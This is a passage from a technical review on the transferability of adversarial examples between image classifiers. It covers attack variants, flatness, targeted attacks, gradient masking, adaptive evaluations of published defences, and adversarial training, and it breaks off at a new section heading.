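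## Why do some sources and attacks transfer better than others?

If attacks transfer by altering features that two models share, then attacks that depend less on the quirks of their source model should transfer better. Researchers can test this by varying either the attack or the pair of models while holding the other fixed.

### Extra steps and the quirks of the source

An attack that takes many steps nearly always fools its source model, but it can transfer worse than a single-step attack. Wang and colleagues made the attacks below on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The figures are the percentages of photographs that each model misclassified.

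| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Momentum and random resizing (DI) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Momentum and a hidden-layer objective (FIA) | 98.0 | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| The same with other feature weights (RPA) | 95.1 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 |
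| Search for a flat region (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |

I-FGSM fooled the source model twice as often as FGSM but was less effective against all twelve other models in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Later steps can exploit fine details of the source's loss that other models lack.

Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM also tends to make smaller changes than FGSM. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6 pixel levels, so a pixel moves the full 16 levels only if its gradient never changes sign. A pixel that moves up six times and down four ends 3.2 levels from where it began, whereas FGSM moves nearly every pixel by 16.

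Momentum sums the gradients of successive steps, so directions that recur accumulate while those that keep reversing cancel out. Adding momentum raised the attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5 to 57.9 per cent. But momentum also keeps pixel values changing in the same direction, which uses more of the allowed perturbation, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Random input transformations give clearer evidence. The DI attack randomly resizes and pads its inputs, which disables perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions. Compared with momentum alone, it raised attack success on Inception v3 from 37.4 to 57.1 per cent and slightly lowered success on the source model. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that flips, crops and similar changes disable bugs but leave ordinary PGD examples effective.

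### Averaging over copies and over models

Momentum and random transformations both work partly by averaging gradients. Take the earlier example of two models whose gradients have a cosine of 0.1, because each gradient combines a shared part of size $a$ with an unrelated part of size $b = 3a$. Suppose the attacker averages $K$ gradients that have the same shared part but mutually perpendicular unrelated parts. The shared part keeps its size and the rest shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so the cosine with the target's gradient becomes

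$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/K}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

This is 0.18 for four gradients and 0.25 for sixteen. It can never exceed 0.32, because the target's own unrelated part remains.

Copies of an image run through one model do not fully meet this assumption, because any quirk that survives resizing appears in all of them. Separate models should share fewer quirks. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together (ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2), success on two vision transformers rose from 14.5 to 32.2 per cent for ViT and from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent for Swin.

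Ghost Networks, which makes variants of a network by randomly switching off units and altering connections, reached only 18.2 per cent on ViT. Wang and colleagues say this is because the variants are too similar. But their figures for the four-model attack do not show how well each added model works alone, so some of the gain may come from including a better source than ResNet-50.

### Aiming at a hidden layer

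Some attacks still change pixels but try to disrupt the source's hidden-layer features instead of raising its final loss. The hope is that models share these features even if they combine them differently in later layers. (Gupta and colleagues' hidden-layer perturbations, which hardly transferred, were different because they bypassed the pixels.)

FIA, the feature importance-aware attack, weights each hidden feature by its effect on the source's output, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. It succeeded more often than momentum alone on VGG-16 (71.2 against 57.9 per cent), but slightly less often on ViT. RPA, the random patch attack, calculates the weights from copies with masked patches of various sizes, which raised success on ViT from 12.6 to 35.9 per cent. The choice of features therefore matters more for transfer than simply attacking a hidden layer. The better weights probably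 favour features that other models also use.

### Does flatness cause transfer?

An adversarial example lies in a flat region if small further changes to the image barely alter the loss. Suppose that, along some direction, the target's loss matches the source's but is shifted by two pixel levels, and that either model errs when its loss exceeds 2.5. A peak with a loss of 6 that is only one level wide will fool only the source, because the target's peak is two levels away. A plateau with a loss of 3 that is eight levels wide will fool both models if the attack stops near the middle. A plateau with a loss of 1 will fool neither. For this reason, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that an attack needs a high loss as well as a flat region.

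Attacks that look for flat regions do transfer well. MEF fooled ViT 68.4 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as momentum alone. But such attacks usually calculate gradients at several nearby points, and averaging those gradients could itself explain the gain. The two explanations are hard to separate, because for random small shifts $u$

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\nabla L(x+u)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_u\left[L(x+u)\right]$$

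An attack that follows the average of nearby gradients therefore increases the average loss of the neighbourhood, which favours broad regions of high loss over narrow peaks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack based mainly on neighbourhood averaging (GRA) fooled ViT 46.3 per cent of the time. PGN, which penalises large gradients to find flat regions, reached 50.1 per cent.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced MEF, acknowledges that the theory linking flatness to transfer is still undeveloped. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that flatness improves transfer if the difference between the source models and the target is limited. In the example above, this means the shift between the two loss curves has to be small compared with the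 width of the plateau.

In November 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argued that existing attacks can mistake a dangerous region for a flat one. They use an adversarial loss $L^{adv}$, the negative of the ordinary loss, so the attacker wants it low. For a neighbourhood $B_\xi$ of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example, they define two measures of flatness:

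$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x' \in B_\xi(x^{adv})}\left[L^{adv}(x') - L^{adv}(x^{adv})\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \max_{x' \in B_\xi(x^{adv})}\left\|\nabla L^{adv}(x')\right\|_2$$

An attack can measure how flat the loss is around an adversarial example by the worst change in loss nearby or by a value based on the steepest gradient nearby. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks using the first measure can get stuck if the radius searched is too small, while attacks using the second can settle on a flat area with a sharp change close by. They call this deceptive flatness. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the two measures. On ImageNet photographs, it found flatter regions and transferred better than six earlier attacks.

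The definitions suggest that the problem lies in how attacks estimate flatness. Within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\xi$, the loss cannot change by more than $\xi$ times the steepest gradient, so $\Psi_0$ can never exceed $\Psi_1$. Calculating $\Psi_1$ exactly would therefore detect any sharp change in the ball. An attack can miss a sharp change only if it samples too few points or the change lies outside the radius.

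Zhang and colleagues also claim a theoretical guarantee of transfer. They first bound the adversarial loss near the example on the source model, a step that follows almost directly from the definitions. To extend the guarantee to the target model, they combine this with a bound from domain generalisation, the study of how models trained on one kind of data perform on another. They also assume that attacks succeed more often on models where the adversarial loss is lower, and support this with two attacks made on Inception v3 and tested on seven other models.

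That assumption is plausible, but it links each model's loss to the same model's errors. It does not show that a flat region of the source's loss makes the target's loss high. Nothing about the source alone could guarantee this, since the target may use other features, as in Tramèr and colleagues' example with the two artificial pixels. Attacks that seek flat regions are successful, but flatness has not yet been shown to cause transfer. A better test would compare adversarial examples with the same source loss and perturbation size that differ only in flatness.

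### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs that three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. As the target for each photograph, they picked a wrong label far in meaning from the right one. They made each attack using either one network or four together, then tested it on networks that had not been used to make it. They measured perturbation size as the root-mean-square change in pixel values.

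| Goal | Source networks | Size of change | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | One | About 23 | 61–95% |
| Untargeted | Four | About 17 | 94–100% |
| Targeted | One | About 23 | 0–4% |
| Targeted | Four | About 30 | 11–46% |

Label plots by Liu and colleagues help explain why untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones. The region with the correct label had nearly the same boundaries in all five networks, which favours untargeted attacks. But each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on the plotted plane, so targeted attacks could not reach most labels there.

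Attacking four networks together moves the input to a point that all four tend to give the chosen label. When Liu and colleagues plotted such an attack, the fifth network, which was not attacked, also had a region with that label, much smaller than the others but with almost the same centre. The perturbations from the joint attack were larger, but their size does not explain the improvement, because enlarging single-source perturbations had not helped the chosen labels transfer.

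They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and models they did not know. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged by eye whether its answer was close to the target label. It was close for 2 per cent of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 18 per cent of those made on four networks together.

Later researchers found that part of the difficulty of transferring targeted attacks came from the loss function. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the chosen class's score (logit) has size $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the source's probability for that class. Once $p_t$ reaches 99.9 per cent, the gradient is only 0.001 and the attack nearly stalls, even though it may not yet fool other models. Using a loss that raises the score directly keeps this gradient at 1.

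In *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, Weng, Luo and Li (2024) instead rescaled the scores to keep the gradient from vanishing. They also mixed hidden features of unaltered images into those of the adversarial image, so the perturbation had to work against competing features. With ResNet-50 as the source, 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, VGG-16 gave the chosen label 91.0 per cent of the time, up from 65.4 per cent for a baseline with random resizing. ViT gave it only 4.5 per cent of the time. Using Inception v3 as the source instead of ResNet-50 lowered the attack's success rate on VGG-16 to 21.6 per cent.

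L2T was the best targeted attack in Wang and colleagues' tables of input transformations as of February 2026. Its success rate averaged 77.6 per cent on the seven undefended models other than its source, and was 41.5 per cent on one of them, ViT. Its perturbations were also smaller than Liu and colleagues' single-source ones, since no pixel could change by more than 16 levels. Liu and colleagues' rates of 0 to 4 per cent therefore no longer hold for undefended models. But L2T still succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time against four of the five defences.

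### Architecture, pretraining and training data

Attacks do not always transfer best between similar architectures. With ResNet-50 as the source, Wang and colleagues' momentum attack had an average success rate of 49.6 per cent on three other convolutional networks and 22.8 per cent on four transformers. But the TGR attack, made on ViT, averaged 68.9 per cent on four convolutional networks and 68.5 per cent on three other transformers. The low rates from ResNet-50 to the transformers may therefore partly reflect how hard the transformers are to fool. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks made on ViT-B did transfer better to transformers, but the gap was smaller than the one in favour of convolutional networks when ResNet-50 was the source. Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks made on ResNet-152 transferred slightly better to GoogLeNet, which kept 11 per cent accuracy, than to the other two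 ResNets, which kept 13 and 18 per cent.

These comparisons change several things at once. In September 2026, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira published a more controlled comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six underlying networks (three convolutional and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated faces at 8/255, using every detector as both source and target.

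The researchers used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks. CW–EOT averages each step over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image, and aims for a set margin beyond the decision boundary. On average, both attacks fooled the detectors they were computed on more than 99 per cent of the time. To isolate the effect of a property, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant properties fixed. The table shows how many percentage points higher transfer success was for the pairs that shared the property.

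| Property that source and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family, with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

A shared backbone mattered most for the transfer of AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW–EOT. Broad architecture family had a fairly small effect on both. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives detectors similar decision boundaries close to an image, while shared data lead different backbones to learn the same fragile cues. CW–EOT's perturbations have to survive random changes to the image, so they may rely more on those cues. But the two attacks also have different target margins, and the researchers did not measure gradients or hidden features, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

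Shared starting weights cannot fully explain the pretraining effect, because most of the matched comparisons involved different backbones. Overlapping training data did not guarantee transfer. CW–EOT succeeded only 13 to 14 per cent of the time between detectors trained on all four types of manipulation, including edited faces, and detectors trained on edited faces alone.

On average, a single source fooled another detector 7.2 per cent of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent with CW–EOT. Choosing the best source and attack for each image raised the rate to 64.5 per cent in the study's stricter worst case, which excluded sources that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. This is an upper limit, since an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which example worked. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not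 measure how much the results depend on chance in training. Telling real faces from fake ones may depend on subtler cues than recognising objects does, so the effect of shared data may differ on CIFAR-10.

### Alignment after one training step

Two networks' gradients can align before either has learned to classify. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights and received different batches of 128 images. At the start, their adversarial directions were almost perpendicular, as random directions in 3,072 dimensions usually are. After one step, the average angle between them on 100 test images was below 40 degrees, although both networks were still only 50 per cent accurate. Their accuracy began to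 improve only at the third and tenth steps.

BenShmuel traced this to the first layer. The updates to its units' weights pointed in related directions, averaging 73 to 76 degrees apart both within and between networks, compared with about 89 degrees for random directions. They probably align because backpropagation makes each unit's update a weighted sum of the training images, and photographs have broad patterns in common. Input gradients are weighted sums of the first-layer weights, so they align too if the first step is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights. The effect was stronger with Adam, a common training algorithm whose first step changes nearly every weight by about the full learning rate.

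The experiment shows that gradients can align through rough statistics of the images, without the useful features that Ilyas and colleagues described. But the small angles do not prove that attacks transferred. BenShmuel subtracted any angle above 90 degrees from 180, so two gradients 140 degrees apart counted as 40 degrees apart, even though a step along one would lower the other model's loss. Also, a network with 50 per cent accuracy on two classes is still at chance, so it has no accuracy above chance for an attack to reduce.

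The early alignment may also have lasting effects. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks to tell airplanes from automobiles with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. Both settings gave similar final accuracy, but the angles between the networks' adversarial directions still differed greatly at the end of training. This only suggests a link to the first few steps, because the learning rate affects all of training. Even so, a new training method could appear to resist transferred attacks merely because its learning rate or optimiser differs from the source model's.

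## How can robust features be told apart from features that are only different?

An attack transferred to a model trained with a new method can fail for four reasons. The model's features may be robust. They may be fragile but different from the source model's. The attack may have been weak. Or the comparison with an ordinary model may have been unfair, because the two models differed in accuracy or architecture, or the chosen images favoured one of them. The transfer success rate can be equally low in all four cases, so researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

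In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) report CIFAR-10 results that show how misleading the rate can be. They attacked several versions of one ResNet with a budget of 8/256, first with PGD examples made on a standard DenseNet and then with white-box PGD. The figures are the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Target | Clean images | Transferred PGD | White-box PGD |
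|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.5 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Standard features from CIFAR-100, last layer retrained on CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 87.1 | 82.2 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.9 | 82.1 | 36.1 |

The second network is much less accurate than the first on clean images but more than twice as accurate under the transferred attack. White-box PGD reduces both networks' accuracy to zero, so the second network's features are different from the source's but no more robust. Only the white-box attack reveals a clear difference between the last two networks. The 36.1 per cent accuracy under that attack may still be an overestimate of robustness, because PGD took only seven steps.

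### A control for each explanation

If attacks from another model trained with the same method fool the target, but attacks from ordinary models do not, the method produces fragile features that its models share. If both kinds of attack fail, the features may be robust, or they may be fragile in a way that differs between training runs.

A white-box attack distinguishes robust features from features that are only different. It follows the target model's own gradient, so having a gradient that points in a different direction from other models' does not protect the target. The attack must use the exact gradient of the trained network, even if the network was trained with another signal. Direct feedback alignment, for example, trains a layer by sending it the output error through a fixed random matrix. This signal is not the gradient of the loss, so an attack that followed it could fail even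 on a fragile model.

Gradients can also be useless to an attacker even when the program computes them correctly. A query-based attack checks for this because it needs only the target's outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted label. Such attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, and they often fail on models that behave randomly.

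To rule out a weak transferred attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking a source model as similar to the target as possible, an undefended version of the target, a strong adversarially trained model, and several source models together. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found that a defended source's own robustness had no significant effect on transfer, but this finding is based on only about ten representative models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.5, the top of the reported range, could easily arise by chance, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) adds that transferred attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, however often they work.

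For a fair comparison, the ordinary baseline needs the same architecture, data and learning rate as the new model, and about the same clean accuracy. Stopping the baseline's training early can match the accuracy, but it can also change how fragile the network is, as in Nakkiran's black and white images. A smaller baseline network is a useful second check. Each method also needs several training runs. Suppose attacks fool five standard models 38, 40, 41, 44 and 47 per cent of the time, and five new ones 36, 37, 39, 43 and 45 per cent. The averages are 42 and 40 per cent, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so these results don't show that the new method is better.

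| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every kind of attack mostly fails, including strong white-box and query-based ones | The features are probably robust at this budget |
| Ordinary sources fail, but same-method sources and white-box attacks succeed | The features are fragile, and differ from those of ordinary models |
| Ordinary and same-method sources fail, but white-box attacks succeed | The features are fragile, and probably differ between training runs |
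| White-box attacks fail, but query-based or transferred ones succeed | The model's gradients mislead the attack |
| Success rises sharply with more steps or better sources | The first attack was weak |
| The advantage disappears against matched baselines | The first comparison was uneven |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The explanation in the first row is the hardest to establish, because a better attack could always disprove it.

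### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. This can easily happen with the toy classifier described earlier, which outputs "cat" when $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 1.1$ is positive. If its designer rounds the score to the nearest 0.01, the output hardly changes, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so a white-box FGSM attack leaves the image unchanged. An attack transferred from the original classifier still succeeds, because the altered image's score rounds to −0.09, which is negative.

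*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause masking. An operation such as rounding can leave the gradient missing or wrong. Random changes to the input or the network can make each gradient reflect a single random draw. A very long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partly.

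They also list five signs of masking:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than many-step attacks;
- attacks without access to the target's gradients beat white-box attacks;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The second sign matters most for work on transfer. A white-box attacker could submit any example that a transferred attack produces, so the best possible white-box attack succeeds on every image where a transferred attack does. If the transferred attack has the higher measured success rate, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, because a white-box attack can have the higher average success rate and still fail on many images where the transferred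 attack works.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, shows the sign clearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it kept 80 per cent accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, about 8/255. Yet examples made on an adversarially trained model without the encoding reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp, only when calculating gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for adversarial training without the encoding.

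The third sign appeared in another defence, which combined many networks through error-correcting codes. Its developers reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. A change of that size can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to numerically unstable calculations. Removing these and strengthening the attack cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

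Passing all five checks does not prove that a model's gradients are sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs miss some cases. Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, says the primary sign of masked gradients is that transferred attacks succeed more than white-box attacks, and it cites the absence of this sign as evidence against masking. The white-box attacks in that study had strong effects, which is itself good evidence against masking. The sign's absence is much weaker evidence when both kinds of attack fail, because masked gradients could stop the white-box attacks while features that differ from the source model's stop the transferred ones. A new training method could produce both conditions, and then only a query-based or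 specially designed attack would reveal the weakness.

### How strong does the attack have to be?

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques to bring the performance of 13 published defences well below the reported levels, although the developers had already tested nearly all of them with attacks described as adaptive.

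One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. The developers had tested the defence with examples from an independently trained copy of the target, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed that it was the strongest, because networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can have very different internal representations. Their own attack estimated the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random points at each step. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, it cut the accuracy of a standard network with the defence from a claimed 13.1 per cent to zero, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent. Resistance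 to examples from a network trained with the same method is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

They also observed that even the best transferred attacks usually succeeded less than half the time. Such an attack leaves the model with more than 50 per cent accuracy, so it cannot disprove a claim that the model keeps, say, 40 per cent accuracy under attack. Attacks on undefended models have improved greatly since then, but the reasoning still holds wherever attacks transfer poorly.

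White-box attacks can also be too weak even when a defence doesn't mask gradients. A defence called Ensemble Diversity trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its developers reported 48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26 per cent. It fell to 20 per cent with 50 steps, 10 per cent with 250, and 7 per cent when they repeated the attack three times per image. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero. To detect attacks that are too weak, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise.

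AutoAttack makes such mistakes less likely. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks that the user does not have to tune. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and a third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the target's scores but not its gradients, so it provides a basic check for gradient masking.

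AutoAttack counts a model as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 26 to 65, accuracy is 60 per cent under each attack alone but 35 per cent under the two combined. AutoAttack's fixed settings also make results comparable between papers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy. The two figures can differ because AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic attack can fully adapt.

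### The test of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A 2024 defence, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows what AutoAttack can miss. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, using predictions from several layers of one network. To combine the predictions, a rule called CrossMax rescales the scores by the highest value for each layer and then for each class. It then takes one of the higher rescaled scores for each class instead of the average. The defence needed no adversarial training, and unlimited attacks on it produced images that resembled the chosen class, as they do for many robust models.

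Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. They found that its loss had many sharp spikes, which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. They then tested the original attack on a version of the network with a new final layer, trained to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

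In their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average, computed adversarial examples on that version, and tested the full defence on them. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
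| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The examples made against the version without CrossMax lowered accuracy far more than PGD on the full defence did, which is the main sign of masking. These examples are not strictly transferred attacks, because the simplified version has the target's weights. With one hundred images, the margin of error around 11 per cent is about 6 points, far too small to explain the fall from 62 per cent. The resemblance of perturbations to real objects was also a poor guide to robustness.

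The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error. Zhang and colleagues' program ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's result, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The researchers now save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

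### Freezing the features and retraining the rest

Attacks on a whole network do not show which of its layers make it robust. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested this by freezing the early layers of adversarially trained networks and retraining the layers above them on ordinary images. ("Transfer learning" means reusing a network for a new task, and has nothing to do with transferred attacks.)

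Researchers divided a large ResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained only those. Before retraining, the CIFAR-10 network had 87.25 per cent accuracy on clean images and 45.84 per cent under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 network had 59.87 and 22.76 per cent. Retraining just the last blocks slightly raised accuracy under attack, but accuracy under attack dropped suddenly as more blocks were retrained. They concluded that robustness came mainly from the features in the earlier layers.

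They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer for a different set of classes. The next table compares features from standard and adversarial training. CW is an attack whose loss uses the scores before the softmax.

| Features learned on | Last layer retrained on | Standard features, clean | Adversarially trained features, clean | The same, under PGD | The same, under CW |
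|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% | 17.43% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The same half | 80.20% | 64.96% | 25.16% | 25.56% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other half | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% | 15.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% | 9.68% |

With standard features, accuracy under both attacks was zero in every row. The adversarially trained features kept some robustness, though less on new classes. Accuracy under PGD was 39 per cent of clean accuracy on the half of the classes from which the network had learned its features, but only 25 to 28 per cent in the other rows. The features are therefore partly specific to the classes used to learn them.

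The reasoning behind the test is simplest for a linear last layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the frozen features and $w_y$ and $w_j$ the weights for the correct class and a wrong one. A perturbation $\delta$ can reduce the correct class's lead by at most

$$\|w_y - w_j\|_2 \, \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

If the lead over every wrong class is larger than this, the prediction cannot change. Training on ordinary images does not directly train the last layer to resist attacks, so any robustness must depend on features that remain useful after the perturbation. Retraining the features can destroy this robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues adapted the whole CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty for changing its features, clean accuracy rose to 89.07 per cent, but accuracy under PGD fell to 0.61 per cent.

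The retrained layers can also mask gradients. Shafahi and colleagues placed extra layers on top of standard features from ImageNet and trained them on CIFAR-100. With five hidden layers, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00 to 6.61 per cent, although the features had not changed. They suspected that the softmax had become so confident that the gradient nearly vanished. Consistent with this, the CW attack reduced accuracy to zero. With adversarially trained features, the network stayed robust under CW. Replacing the upper layers cannot remove masking in the frozen layers, so the test still needs a query-based attack.

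Here too, testing only with transferred attacks would make features look more robust than they are. Davchev and colleagues froze features from a CIFAR-100 network trained on FGSM examples and retrained its last layer on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The retrained network had 54.0 per cent accuracy under transferred PGD, compared with 30.2 per cent for a network with standard features, but both had zero accuracy under white-box PGD.

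Some of the frozen features may be robust even when the test fails, because the new layers may rely on fragile ones. Suppose the features include both the bright patch and the faint texture from the earlier example of cats and dogs. Both predict the label almost perfectly, so ordinary training may give them equal weight, and an attacker can then reverse the sum by reversing the texture. A further test is to train the upper layers on adversarial examples while the features stay frozen, which favors using the patch alone. Davchev and colleagues retrained only the last block of layers on PGD examples, using standard CIFAR-100 features, and the network still did not become robust.

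## Does adversarial training make models resist transferred attacks?

Davchev and colleagues retrained only the last block of a network, but adversarial training normally adjusts every layer. Networks trained this way resist most attacks crafted against ordinary networks, but they are less resistant to attacks crafted against other adversarially trained networks.

### How the objective discourages fragile features

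Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss in the formula given earlier, which an inner attack, usually PGD, estimates for each batch of images.

A linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ shows most simply what this does to features. The correct class leads by $y\,(w \cdot x)$, and the loss $\ell$ falls as that lead grows. The worst perturbation changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so

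$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L = \ell\left(y\,(w \cdot x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1\right)$$

An attack can therefore reduce the lead by $\epsilon$ for each unit of weight, however useful the pixel is. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, a bright patch shifted its pixels by 0.2 and a faint texture by 0.01. A unit of weight on a patch pixel adds 0.2 to the average lead, and an attack at $\epsilon = 8/255$ removes 0.031, which leaves a net gain of 0.169. On a texture pixel, the weight adds 0.01 and the attack removes the same 0.031, which leaves a net loss of 0.021. Adversarial training therefore does better without the texture, although standard training uses both patterns.

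The result depends on the perturbation budget. A pattern that shifts its pixels by 0.05 still helps the classifier under attacks at 8/255 (0.031), so training at that budget does not discourage the classifier from using it. An attack at 16/255 (0.063) reverses the pattern.

Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst-case loss, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. A network trained against a weak attack may resist little else. For example, Davchev and colleagues' FGSM-trained network was still fragile under white-box PGD. Training against a stronger attack makes networks more robust. At a perturbation size of 8/255, white-box PGD usually reduces a standard network's accuracy to about zero, but Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 62 per cent on CIFAR-10, and Shafahi and colleagues' kept about 23 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100.

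### Attacks on adversarially trained targets

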